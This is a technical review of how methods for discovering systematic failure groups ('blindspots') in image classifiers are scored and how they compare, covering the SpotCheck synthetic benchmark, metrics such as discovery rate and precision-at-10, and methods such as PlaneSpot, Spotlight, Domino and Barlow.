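Precision-at-10 can score the same output differently. If the ten best-fitting images in A are all among its 45 correct ones, the method gets a perfect score for the first blindspot from A alone, even though A covers less than half of that blindspot. The score for the second blindspot depends entirely on how the method ranks the images in C. It is 1 if the top ten all come from the 40 correct images, and 0 if they all come from the other 30.

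To find out why a method missed a blindspot, Plumb and colleagues sort the blindspot's images into four groups: images the method never returned, images it found (those in a set that belongs to the blindspot), images in merged sets, and images in impure sets. A merged set consists mostly of images from true blindspots but mixes several of them, while an impure set contains too many images from outside all of them. In the example, 50 of the 70 images in C (71%) come from one blindspot or the other, so at a threshold of 0.8 the set is impure. Removing ten of the unrelated images would raise the share to 83% and make it a merged set. Developers of discovery methods can use this distinction to decide whether a method needs to separate blindspots better or keep out more unrelated images.

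### Counting false discoveries

Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's blindspots. Without one, the formula would count real but unlisted blindspots as false discoveries. Plumb and colleagues therefore report the rate for synthetic images but not for photographs.

Researchers can still calculate a discovery rate for photographs, because it requires only the blindspots they induced. But an incomplete list of known blindspots can distort this score too. If natural blindspots fill most of the ten places in a method's output, the induced one may be left out.

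Zhang and colleagues made the list complete by editing the predictions instead. For their benchmark of object detectors, people matched errors to failure groups that experts had defined. The researchers then replaced the model's predictions with the correct answers for every object outside those groups. The remaining errors are real, but the edited model has no blindspots outside the list.

To calculate the false discovery rate, Plumb and colleagues counted only as many sets from the top of a method's list as it needed to reach its discovery rate. They let each method return ten sets, but no synthetic model had more than three blindspots, so counting every surplus set would have made the methods look worse than they were. If the method in the worked example had returned its sets in the order A, B, C, it would have needed only the first two at thresholds of 0.8, and its false discovery rate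 would have been 0 instead of 1/3.

This rule can't be applied when a method covers no blindspot, because there is no point at which to stop counting. Plumb and colleagues left such settings out of the false discovery rate. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes weak methods look better than they are. A method could return ten useless sets in half of its settings and still have a false discovery rate of zero if it made no false discoveries in the other half. Only its low discovery rate would reveal the problem.

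### When two answers describe the same failures

Scoring a method against a complete list of blindspots can still be unfair if the failures can be correctly described in another way. Suppose images have two yes-or-no features, X and Y, with 100 images for each combination. The model fails whenever at least one feature is present.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | Correct | Wrong |
| X = 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

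Researchers might describe these 300 failures as two blindspots, {X = 1} and {X = 0 and Y = 1}. A discovery method might instead return {X = 1 and Y = 0} and {Y = 1}. Both answers describe the same failures, and neither is better.

With the thresholds at 0.8, however, the method scores zero. Its first set lies entirely within {X = 1} but covers only half of it. Its second set draws half of its images from each true blindspot, so it belongs to neither. The method therefore covers no blindspot, even though it returned every failure and no other images. With the thresholds at 0.5, the second set would belong to both blindspots and the discovery rate would be 1, so lenient thresholds can hide the problem.

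Plumb and colleagues call such a list of blindspots ambiguous, because two blindspots that are neighbours in the grid of possible feature combinations form one connected region, which someone else could divide differently. To prevent this, they require the definitions of any two blindspots to give different values for at least two features that both mention. The pair {X = 1} and {X = 0 and Y = 1} breaks the rule because both definitions mention only X. With just two features, the only permitted pairs are the two diagonals of the grid, and no set of three blindspots is possible.

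Under the rule, each blindspot added to a model has to differ from all the earlier ones in two ways, so adding blindspots requires more features in the images and in the blindspot definitions. Partly for this reason, the synthetic images have six to eight varying features, and each blindspot uses five to seven of them. Blindspots in the same model also become more closely related as more are added. The synthetic tests therefore give little information about broad blindspots, such as all images that contain text.

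The researchers had to keep blindspots in the COCO photographs from overlapping. If the task was to detect animals, they dropped every picture that showed more than one kind of animal, because a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant could belong to two blindspots at once.

### Scores based on precision alone

Some recent evaluations leave recall out. *CB-SLICE* uses precision-at-10 and adds matched group frequency (MGF). For each true blindspot, it selects the returned set with the highest precision-at-10, Ψ̂₍ₘ₎, and calculates the share of the whole set that comes from that blindspot:

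MGF = (1/M) Σₘ |Ψ̂₍ₘ₎ ∩ Ψₘ| / |Ψ̂₍ₘ₎|

MGF is the blindspot precision of the matched set, averaged over the true blindspots. In the worked example, if A is the match for the first blindspot and C for the second, MGF is (0.90 + 0.57)/2, or about 0.74. Unlike precision-at-10, MGF accounts for the 30 images in C that don't belong to the second blindspot, but it doesn't measure how much of either blindspot the method missed. A set of ten images, all from a blindspot of 1,000, would score perfectly on both measures.

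*CB-SLICE* acknowledges that MGF may favour many small sets over a few large ones, but considers this desirable because a broad group can contain several distinct failures. For example, the model might misclassify young blond men and blond men with rosy cheeks for different reasons. The paper rejects completeness, a score that is highest when all images from a true group are in one returned set, because it would favour methods that combine these distinct failures.

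That is a good argument against completeness, but not against the blindspot recall of Plumb and colleagues. They calculate recall over a union of sets, so a method can return young men and men with rosy cheeks separately without lowering its recall. Recall falls only when blond men appear in none of the sets that belong to the blindspot.

Blindspot recall also penalises methods like CB-SLICE, which return only misclassified images. Networks correctly classify about 80% of landbirds on water, so such a method can cover at most about 20% of that group and would fail even the 0.3 threshold, however well it grouped the errors. The problem disappears when researchers induce a blindspot in which nearly every image is misclassified. When a smaller share is misclassified, recall counts against these methods, but scoring on precision alone favours them, because known error groups make up a larger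 share of the errors than of all images.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to prefer precision over recall. People can describe the same errors broadly or narrowly, so a returned set may be part of one true group or span several. Recall then depends on the rule for matching returned sets to true groups. The worked example shows that this rule matters, but precision-at-10 also depends on a matching rule, since it keeps the best match for each true group. The argument is a better reason to state the rule and report results at several thresholds than to drop recall.

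Zhang and colleagues reported a form of recall alongside precision-at-10. They asked a language model whether each returned description was related in meaning to any of the true groups. The 102 descriptions from their method matched 90% of the true groups, and 74% of the descriptions were relevant. The method from *HiBug2* matched 71% of the groups but needed 3,666 combinations of tags, of which only 36% were relevant. Precision-at-10 does not measure how many irrelevant results a developer would have to read. However, "related in meaning" is a looser test than sharing images, and the result depends on the language model's judgement.

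All these scores depend on annotations that identify the true groups. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues propose using their link count, which measures how closely the images in a set are connected in a representation. As evidence, they report that it ranks four discovery methods in much the same order as precision does. Their own method came first on both, but it searches directly for well-connected sets, so its high link count is unsurprising. The other three ranked in the same order on both scores for rare groups and noisy labels. For misleading correlations, Domino had the higher precision-at-10 but Spotlight had the higher link count.

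## How the methods under test search for blindspots

Most discovery methods share a basic design, which Plumb and colleagues break down into three choices: how to represent the images, whether to reduce the number of dimensions in that representation, and what kind of model to use on the result to identify the images in a blindspot. They call the last choice the hypothesis class. Each choice builds in an assumption about what blindspots look like, so a method may miss those that don't fit.

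| Method | Representation | Reduction | Hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | None | A ball-shaped region |
| MCSD | CLIP | None | A set of linked neighbours |
| GEORGE | The classifier's own | UMAP, to one or two dimensions | Clusters within each class |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | scvis, to two dimensions | Gaussian mixture |
| Domino | CLIP | PCA, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian mixture with labels and predictions |
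| Barlow | A separate, adversarially robust network | None | Decision tree |
| CB-SLICE | Concept scores inside the classifier | Influential concepts only | Gaussian mixture |

Eyuboglu and colleagues note that if a classifier relies on a misleading feature, its own representation probably records that feature. The representation is less likely to distinguish a group that was rare in training, because the classifier had little need to learn what sets the group apart. CLIP may still separate such a group, and a method that uses CLIP needs only the classifier's predictions. But CLIP also separates images by differences that don't affect the classifier.

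Clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, but reducing the dimensions loses information. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the images vary most. A rare group adds little to the overall variation, so PCA may drop the direction that distinguishes it. UMAP, t-SNE and scvis are designed to keep similar images close together. They can reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, but groups that were separate may then overlap.

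### Searching for one bad region at a time

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, tested on language models and recommender systems as well as image classifiers, looks for a region of the representation where the average loss is high. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, and a larger τ makes it smaller. An image with representation xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

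The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge, and 0 at the edge and beyond. Later papers describe the region as Gaussian, but a Gaussian curve never quite reaches zero. If ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i, Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight S:

maximise Σᵢ (kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ) ℓᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Spotlight sets a minimum size for each region, because otherwise the best region would contain only the image with the highest loss. It starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find another region, Spotlight reduces each image's loss in proportion to the image's weight in the region just found, then searches again.

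There is no formula for choosing S, so d'Eon and colleagues compared regions of different sizes by eye. Regions of about 0.1% of the dataset had no clear theme, and regions of about 10% included too many images with low loss. They chose 2% for image classifiers. With that setting, if a blindspot makes up 0.5% of the images, at least three quarters of the region's weight must come from other images.

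Spotlight should do well on blindspots that form one compact group, including those that span several classes. The 2021 version of *The Spotlight* describes a region in ImageNet of many kinds of tools, which the network had trouble telling apart. The method should do worse on scattered images, such as the frisbees without dogs or people. It also uses only the size of the loss, so it cannot distinguish a missed car from a false alarm with the same loss.

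A ball is also a poor fit for a long or curved group. Photographs of an object seen from gradually changing angles, for example, might form a chain in which each image is close to the next but the two ends are far apart. Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD), by Yu and colleagues, drops the requirement that all images lie near one centre. It uses the same links as their measure of coherence, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i in a pretrained representation, and 0 otherwise. It then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 by solving

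maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards links between the chosen images, and λ sets the balance. MCSD returns the images with the highest weights, up to a share α of the n images. To find another set, it removes these images and repeats the search.

MCSD should therefore cope with curved groups, but it still favours images with many links to one another. Losses and links are never negative, so giving an image more weight never lowers the total, and there is always a best solution that reaches the size limit. If the blindspot is half the allowed size, the other half of the returned set has to come from outside the blindspot.

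### Dividing a class into groups

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to train better classifiers, but its first stage can also serve as a discovery method. This stage uses UMAP to reduce the dimension of the classifier's representation, then clusters the images of each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares how close images are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one. It then divides the clusters further to recover small groups, and discards the divisions that look spurious. The second stage trains a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters in place of known groups.

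GEORGE clusters the images within each class, which should suit a distinct kind of image hidden inside one class, such as benign skin lesions with coloured patches. It would split a failure that affects tools in general among the classes for individual tools. D'Eon and colleagues did not run GEORGE on ImageNet's validation set because the clustering also failed on small classes, in this case of only 50 images.

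GEORGE's clusters mostly reflect how similar the images are, not whether the classifier gets them right, so a cluster may mix the blindspot with similar images that are classified correctly. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each image's loss to its representation as one more coordinate often failed to fix this, probably because the hundreds of other coordinates outweighed the loss.

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced alongside their tests, reduces the representation before adding information about errors. It takes the images of one class and uses scvis to place them on a two-dimensional map. Biologists first used scvis to identify cell types, a task that also involves finding small groups in high-dimensional data. PlaneSpot rescales both map coordinates to run from 0 to 1, then adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w.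 An image thus becomes three numbers:

r = (s₁, s₂, w × confidence)

A Gaussian mixture model divides these points into clusters. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 20 images with 15 errors scores 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, ahead of a cluster of 100 images with 30 errors, which scores 9. A cluster of one misclassified image scores only 1, so tiny clusters with 100% error rates don't fill the top of the list.

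PlaneSpot should work well when low-confidence images form a patch on the map. Like GEORGE, it searches one class at a time, so it would split a failure that spans several classes. The two-dimensional map can also place two blindspots so close together that the mixture model merges them. Plumb and colleagues examined such maps of real photographs and found that many known blindspots were small clusters or had unusual shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

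### Including labels and predictions

Domino builds the classifier's errors into the clustering itself. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the images come from several slices, and that each slice has its own typical position in CLIP's space, mix of labels and mix of predictions. If zᵢ is the CLIP representation of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction, Domino looks for the slices that maximise

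Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a Gaussian density, and the last two factors are the frequencies of the label and the prediction within the slice. Without them, the model would be an ordinary Gaussian mixture model.

The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions count. Suppose an image fits two slices equally well by position and label, but its prediction, "no car", makes up 80% of the predictions in one slice and 40% in the other. The first slice is twice as probable at γ = 1, and 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as probable at γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used. A large γ produces slices with similar errors, even if the images have less in common, while a small γ produces slices of similar images, which the classifier may handle correctly.

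Domino starts from clusters in which nearly all images share a label and a prediction, such as cars classified as "no car". It fits 25 slices and returns those in which the proportions of labels and predictions differ most. This rule can miss slices in which opposite errors cancel out. If a slice contained ten missed cars and ten false alarms, half its labels and half its predictions would be "car", so the difference would be zero although every prediction was wrong. Domino's starting clusters and its likelihood both reduce the chance of such slices.

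Domino describes a slice by averaging the CLIP representations of its images and subtracting the average for the slice's most common class. For a slice of vintage cars, subtracting the average for cars should leave mainly what distinguishes them from other cars. Domino then returns the phrase whose CLIP representation has the largest dot product with the result. The candidate phrases for ImageNet were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, and those for chest X-rays came from doctors' reports. *HiBug2* gives "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the confusing descriptions that such methods can produce.

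Domino's assumptions best suit blindspots that captions would mention and whose errors are all of one type. Ordinary CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate models on X-rays paired with reports. Domino loses much of its advantage when there is no suitable text for such training.

### Yes-or-no rules

Barlow describes failures with rules instead of regions. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) took the features for these rules from an adversarially robust network, one trained to classify images correctly even after the most harmful small change to their pixels. Individual features are easier to interpret in such a network than in an ordinary one. To show what a feature responds to, Barlow displays the images that activate it most, marks the relevant areas and alters the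 images to exaggerate the feature. The network under test need not be robust.

Barlow first groups images by their label, to study misses, or by the classifier's prediction, to study false alarms. Within a group, it selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier is wrong. It then trains a decision tree to predict errors from these features. The tree splits the images by whether a feature is above or below a threshold, and each leaf at the end of a branch is a hypothesised blindspot.

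One feature responded to buckles in ImageNet's photographs of purses. The classifier misclassified 31% of all purses, but 42% of those on which this feature was weak. That group contained 64% of the errors, which implies an error rate of about 21% on the other purses. Barlow ranks leaves by their error rate multiplied by their share of all errors. For leaves of the same tree, this gives the same order as PlaneSpot's ranking, because dividing every score by the total number of errors doesn't change their order.

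Singla and colleagues limited their trees to three levels to keep the rules readable. Barlow should therefore find failures that depend on the presence or absence of one or two visible things, if the robust network has a feature for each. It should have difficulty finding a blindspot defined by five features, or by a blend of features that no single threshold separates. Plumb and colleagues allowed deeper trees in their tests, but each extra level leaves fewer images in each leaf.

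### Tracing errors to concepts

The phrases that Domino attaches to a slice come from CLIP and may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, avoids this by working only with concept bottleneck models. The second part of such a model receives only the concept probabilities from the first, so a researcher can set a concept to present or absent and see how the output changes.

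CB-SLICE first selects the concepts with the most influence on the misclassified images. If ĉᵢ is the model's probability that concept i is present and ŷ is its predicted distribution over classes, the score for an image is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical, so a concept that never changes the prediction scores zero. Suppose a model gives a bird a probability of 0.7 of being medium-sized and 0.6 of being a waterbird. If setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.2, the divergence is 0.33. If setting it to present raises the probability to 0.8, the divergence is 0.09. The score is 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.09, or about 0.16.

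CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the top concepts. The scores measure a concept's influence without using its true value, so an influential concept can be kept even if the model always predicts that concept correctly.

The second step clusters the misclassified images by their scores on the selected concepts. CB-SLICE converts each probability into a logit, log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and fits a Gaussian mixture model. It also trains two simple classifiers that receive only an image's membership probabilities for the clusters. One must recover the image's true concepts, and the other the concepts that the model predicted. The total loss is

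L = L_mixture + λ(L_true + L_predicted)

The two extra terms favour clusters where the images share the same content and the model makes the same mistakes about it. Domino uses labels and predictions for a similar purpose, but only at the class level.

In the third step, CB-SLICE explains each cluster, again by intervening on concepts. It sets a concept to present or absent and measures how much an image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest average effect become the cluster's keywords, each marked as present or absent. These keywords explain why images are in the cluster, not why the model misclassified them. The first step partly addresses this limitation by admitting only concepts that affect the predicted class.

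Comparing the keywords with the true annotations helps locate the fault. In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, one cluster contained pairs where the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In the cluster of uncoloured (1, 1) pairs, the keyword concepts were all correct, but the second part of the model had seen too few examples of that combination. This contradicts the paper's opening claim that systematic errors in such models must come from the concept predictions.

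Since there may be many clusters, CB-SLICE ranks them by how consistently the model chooses the same wrong class and how similar the concept scores are, with a penalty for very small clusters. It should work well when failures come from misjudged concepts or rare combinations of concepts. Its main weakness is that it needs complete and accurate concept annotations, because it cannot name a cause missing from them, such as an artefact from one scanner. To study an ordinary network, researchers would first have to build a concept bottleneck model on top of it or train a separate one, whose failures might differ from the original network's.

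### Starting from descriptions

The methods described so far group images first and describe the groups afterwards, if at all. *HiBug2* calls this "slice-then-tag" and reverses the order. It prompts a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images. Each attribute has a list of possible tags, such as "standing" or "lying down" for pose, and the method gives every image one tag per attribute.

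HiBug2 has to check many combinations of tags for poor accuracy. Ten attributes with four tags each give 5¹⁰ − 1, or nearly 10 million, combinations, because each attribute can take one of its four tags or be left out. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag can raise or lower accuracy, but it cannot increase the number of matching images. Once a combination matches fewer than ten images, HiBug2 can therefore safely skip every larger combination that includes it. Finally, it removes combinations on which the classifier does better than on the broader groups that contain them.

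This method should work well for blindspots defined by several features that are easy to name, even when their images are scattered in a representation. It cannot find a blindspot if the GPT model never proposes the relevant attribute, and wrong tags put images in the wrong groups.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses text about the images to search for blindspots. It learns a projection from the classifier's representation into a space shared with text. For one class, it subtracts the average position of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, then retrieves the sentences from captions or medical reports that best match the difference. For collapsed lungs, these sentences mentioned chest tubes. A language model is given the sentences but no images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on. LADDER then scores every image for each attribute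 and checks whether the error rate is higher where the attribute seems to be absent.

LADDER is better suited to failures caused by a missing clue, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, than to failures caused by something present in the picture. Liu and colleagues, whose framework also draws on reports or metadata, instead look for attributes whose presence goes with more errors. LADDER's use of averages also limits it, because a small blindspot among many unrelated errors barely shifts the average position.

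GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues' method for object detectors, generates full descriptions instead of tags. Some come from a language model given only the task, and others from captions of particular regions in the images. The method scores how well an object fits a description by how much more likely the image-and-text model is to answer "yes" than "no". Full descriptions can express relationships, such as one object partly hiding another, which separate tags capture poorly.

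By default, GH-ESD checks for a rise in errors only among objects with scores above 0.5. If a detector failed equally often on all of those objects, GH-ESD would find no rise and could reject a correct description. Blindspots induced with wrong labels may come close to this case, because the model can fail on nearly every member of the group.

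## Tests on synthetic images, where every blindspot is known

Researchers can know every blindspot only if they know everything that varies in the images. No collection of photographs comes with a list of everything that varies, so Plumb and colleagues built a test called SpotCheck, using software that draws simple pictures from such a list. A first version appeared in the workshop paper *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), and Plumb and colleagues published a fuller version in a journal in 2023.

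The idea comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. These maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary classifier uses. For *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar therefore trained networks to follow a chosen rule on tiny pictures of a letter and two boxes, such as answering "yes" only if both boxes were present. They tested ten saliency methods. Most did reasonably well on average when the rule depended on a single object, but none met even a lenient standard of 50% overlap when it depended on several. SpotCheck takes the same approach, but with known failures instead of known rules.

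### Drawing the images

A SpotCheck picture has a background and up to four kinds of object: squares, rectangles, circles and text. Each feature has two possible values.

| Part of the picture | Features |
|---|---|
| Background | White or grey; plain or speckled |
| Each kind of object | Absent or present; normal or small; blue or orange; plain or striped |
| Squares only | One or two |

The classifier predicts whether the picture contains a square. Each dataset includes squares and one to three of the other kinds of object, and six to eight features vary. The software picks each varying feature's value uniformly at random, keeps the other features at their defaults, and places the objects at random without overlap. It also records whether the square is above or below the middle of the picture. This position can help define a blindspot but doesn't count towards the six to eight varying features.

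A blindspot is a list of five to seven feature values. For example, "speckled background, orange striped square, text" fixes five features: the background's texture, the square's presence, colour and texture, and the presence of text. Requiring the text to be orange would add a sixth. A definition that mentions an object's colour, size or texture must also require the object to be present, so that no blindspot depends on the properties of an absent object.

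These definitions determine how many images a blindspot contains. Plumb and colleagues gave the discovery methods only images with squares, so requiring a square excludes nothing. Each additional feature halves the number of remaining images. A blindspot defined by k features makes up about (1/2)^(k−1) of these images, which is 1 in 16 for five features, 1 in 32 for six and 1 in 64 for seven. Because blindspots with more features always contain fewer images, the test cannot show whether methods have trouble with complicated definitions or with small groups.

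The main experiment used 100 settings, each with one to three blindspots. Plumb and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each setting, using wrong labels to induce the blindspots. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

### Results for four methods

Each method could return up to ten sets of images. It got credit for finding a blindspot only if it returned at least 80% of the blindspot's images, in sets where at least 80% of the images belonged to that blindspot. The researchers used 20 separate settings to tune each method's main hyperparameter, a number the user has to choose before running the method. The table gives averages over the 100 test settings, with standard errors of 0.03 or 0.04 for the discovery rates and 0.01 for the false discovery rates.

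| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Barlow found fewer than half of the blindspots, even in pictures made of a few coloured shapes. Its low false discovery rate is less impressive because the average excludes every setting in which a method found nothing. PlaneSpot's lead over Spotlight is about twice the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two estimates as independent. The same researchers developed both PlaneSpot and the benchmark.

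The benchmark probably favours PlaneSpot and Spotlight, because both search the classifier's own representation. A classifier that has learned the wrong labels for blindspot images must separate them in that representation from similar images outside the blindspot. Domino uses CLIP's representation and Barlow uses a robust network's, and neither model was trained to make that separation. Domino's discovery rate rose to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues gave it the classifier's representation instead.

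### Number, narrowness and defining features

The researchers varied several factors independently, so they could estimate the effect of each. As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, all four methods had lower discovery rates and higher false discovery rates. Earlier tests, including those of Eyuboglu and colleagues, mostly used models with a single blindspot and may have overstated the methods' performance. However, SpotCheck may exaggerate the effect, because its rule for preventing ambiguous answer keys makes each added blindspot more similar to the earlier ones, which could make them harder to tell apart.

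PlaneSpot, Domino and Barlow also found fewer of the narrower blindspots. Spotlight was the exception, at least with the hyperparameter Plumb and colleagues chose.

How well the methods worked also depended on which features defined a blindspot. The researchers compared blindspots that did and did not depend on a striped texture, on a circle, or on the square's position. PlaneSpot and Spotlight were less sensitive to these differences than Domino and Barlow, as one would expect if the classifier's own representation encodes whatever features define its failures.

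All four methods were worse at finding blindspots that depended on position. A likely reason is that position varies continuously. A square just above the middle of the picture looks almost the same as one just below it, whereas a striped square looks quite different from a plain one. When a blindspot's boundary separates very similar images, a method that groups similar images will tend to put images from both sides in the same group. Narrowness could also explain part of the result, since a definition with seven features is more likely to include position than one with five, but it cannot explain the result for Spotlight, which did no worse on narrow blindspots.

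### Hyperparameters tuned with the answer key

The results depended heavily on settings that a developer would normally have to choose without known blindspots to check against. In the tuning runs, Barlow's discovery rate was 0.07 with the three levels that Singla and colleagues had allowed and 0.48 with eleven.

Shallow trees fail because too many features define each SpotCheck blindspot. A path through three levels tests at most three features, but even the broadest blindspots depend on four besides the square's presence. If the path gets three of those four right, about half the images in its leaf are still from outside the blindspot, so the leaf's precision is about 0.5, well below 0.8.

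PlaneSpot's discovery rate depended on how much weight it gave the classifier's confidence. When it grouped images only by their position on the two-dimensional map, the rate was 0.57. Adding confidence with a weight of 0.025 raised the rate to 0.95, even though the added coordinate ranged only from 0 to 0.025 and each map coordinate ranged from 0 to 1. Weights of 0.05 and 0.1 gave rates of 0.88 and 0.87. Domino's rate was highest at γ = 10, where it reached 0.72, and fell to 0.48 at γ = 5.

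Spotlight's hyperparameter is the minimum size of the region it searches for, as a share of the images. Spotlight scored 0.88 with a minimum of either 1% or 2%, but only 0.49 with 0.5% and 0.48 with 4%. Although its average score was the same at 1% and 2%, its success at these two settings differed significantly depending on how many features defined a blindspot.

The next table gives a rough calculation that suggests why. It treats a region's total weight as a number of images and shows the largest share of a region that one blindspot could fill.

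| Features in the blindspot | Share of images | Minimum 1% | Minimum 2% | Minimum 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 100% | 78% | 39% |

No single minimum region size suits a model with both broad and narrow blindspots. If each region must contain at least 2% of the images, one centred on a seven-feature blindspot falls just short of the required 80% purity. A minimum of 1% avoids this but can leave too much of a broad blindspot uncovered. If regions stay close to that size, ten of them contain about 10% of the images, but covering 80% of three five-feature blindspots takes 15%.

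All four methods did 5 to 9 points worse on the 100 test settings than on the 20 used for tuning. Some decline is normal when researchers pick the value that worked best on a small sample. A developer with a real classifier has no known blindspots to tune on and would probably do worse still.

### Merged blindspots

To find out why the methods failed, Plumb and colleagues sorted the images from the blindspots each method missed into four groups: never returned, correctly found, merged with another blindspot, and mixed with too many unrelated images. The table gives the average shares, which do not all add up to exactly 100%.

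| Method | Not returned | Found | Merged | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

Merging accounts for at least a third of the images in every row. It can happen only when a model has more than one blindspot, which helps explain why discovery rates fell as blindspots were added.

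When PlaneSpot missed a blindspot, it had usually found none of it, whereas Spotlight had found nearly half of each one it missed, on average. Some of Spotlight's misses would probably count as successes if the recall threshold were lower than 0.8, so PlaneSpot's lead may depend partly on that strict threshold.

A method might merge two blindspots because its representation places them in the same spot, where no clustering algorithm could separate them. Plumb and colleagues checked whether this explained the merging in PlaneSpot, which merged blindspots most often. They inspected its maps for the ten settings in which at least half of the missed images were in merged sets. In eight of the ten, the blindspots were easy to tell apart by eye. The map, and therefore the representation behind it, contained the information needed to separate them, but the clustering step failed to use it.

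This is good evidence about PlaneSpot's maps but only indirect evidence about the other methods. The researchers also knew how many blindspots each model had, which makes it easier to see two groups where an algorithm finds one.

The way these methods use errors may make them more likely to merge blindspots. In SpotCheck, the classifier gives the wrong answer with similar confidence for nearly all images in all blindspots. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate therefore separates blindspots from the other images but not from each other. Domino's use of labels and predictions has the same limitation, because every missed square has the same label and prediction. But leaving this information out does not solve the problem, as PlaneSpot's score of 0.57 without it shows.

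Spotlight was the only method that failed to return a sizeable share of the images, so Plumb and colleagues suggested that methods should divide up the whole dataset instead of picking out a few regions. They also concluded from Barlow's many impure sets that decision trees, which test one feature at a time, are not a promising way to describe blindspots.

### Why two dimensions were enough

To see whether PlaneSpot loses anything important by working in two dimensions, Plumb and colleagues varied its reduction step on 50 other settings.

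| Reduction | Dimensions | Discovery rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

PlaneSpot did worse when it kept more dimensions. One possible reason is that the single confidence coordinate counts for less among 16 others than among two. Another is that PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters using a penalty that grows with how many numbers are needed to describe them. If each cluster can have any elliptical shape, describing its centre and shape takes 9 numbers in three dimensions (two from the map and one for confidence), but 170 in 17 dimensions. The penalty for an extra cluster is therefore much larger in 17 dimensions, which favours fewer, bigger clusters and so more merging.

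The type of dimensionality reduction also matters. PCA, which can lose the direction that sets a rare group apart, did worse than scvis and t-SNE. It also did worse on photographs from COCO, with a discovery rate of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for both scvis and t-SNE. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis over t-SNE because scvis runs faster on large datasets.

### Later tests of the same kind

Wang and colleagues used a smaller version of SpotCheck in 2023 to test InfEmbed, a method that groups images by which training images affected them. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were missing. InfEmbed gives each image a list of numbers such that multiplying two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results yields the influence of one image on the other. It then runs k-means on these lists. If only the classifier's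 final layer is considered, two images tend to end up in the same group when the following product is large:

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

Here x and x′ are the representations of the two images, y and y′ their labels, and p and p′ the classifier's predicted probabilities. The first factor is large when the classifier makes the same mistake on both images, and the second is large when their representations are similar.

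InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85), but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 against 0.07). The 0.06 difference in discovery rate is smaller than InfEmbed's standard error of 0.09, so it may be due to chance. Only four features varied in this version of the test, which makes the blindspots broader and presumably easier to find. The discovery rates and standard errors for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow match the original ones to two decimal places, so Wang and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper. If so, they are not a fair comparison for InfEmbed.

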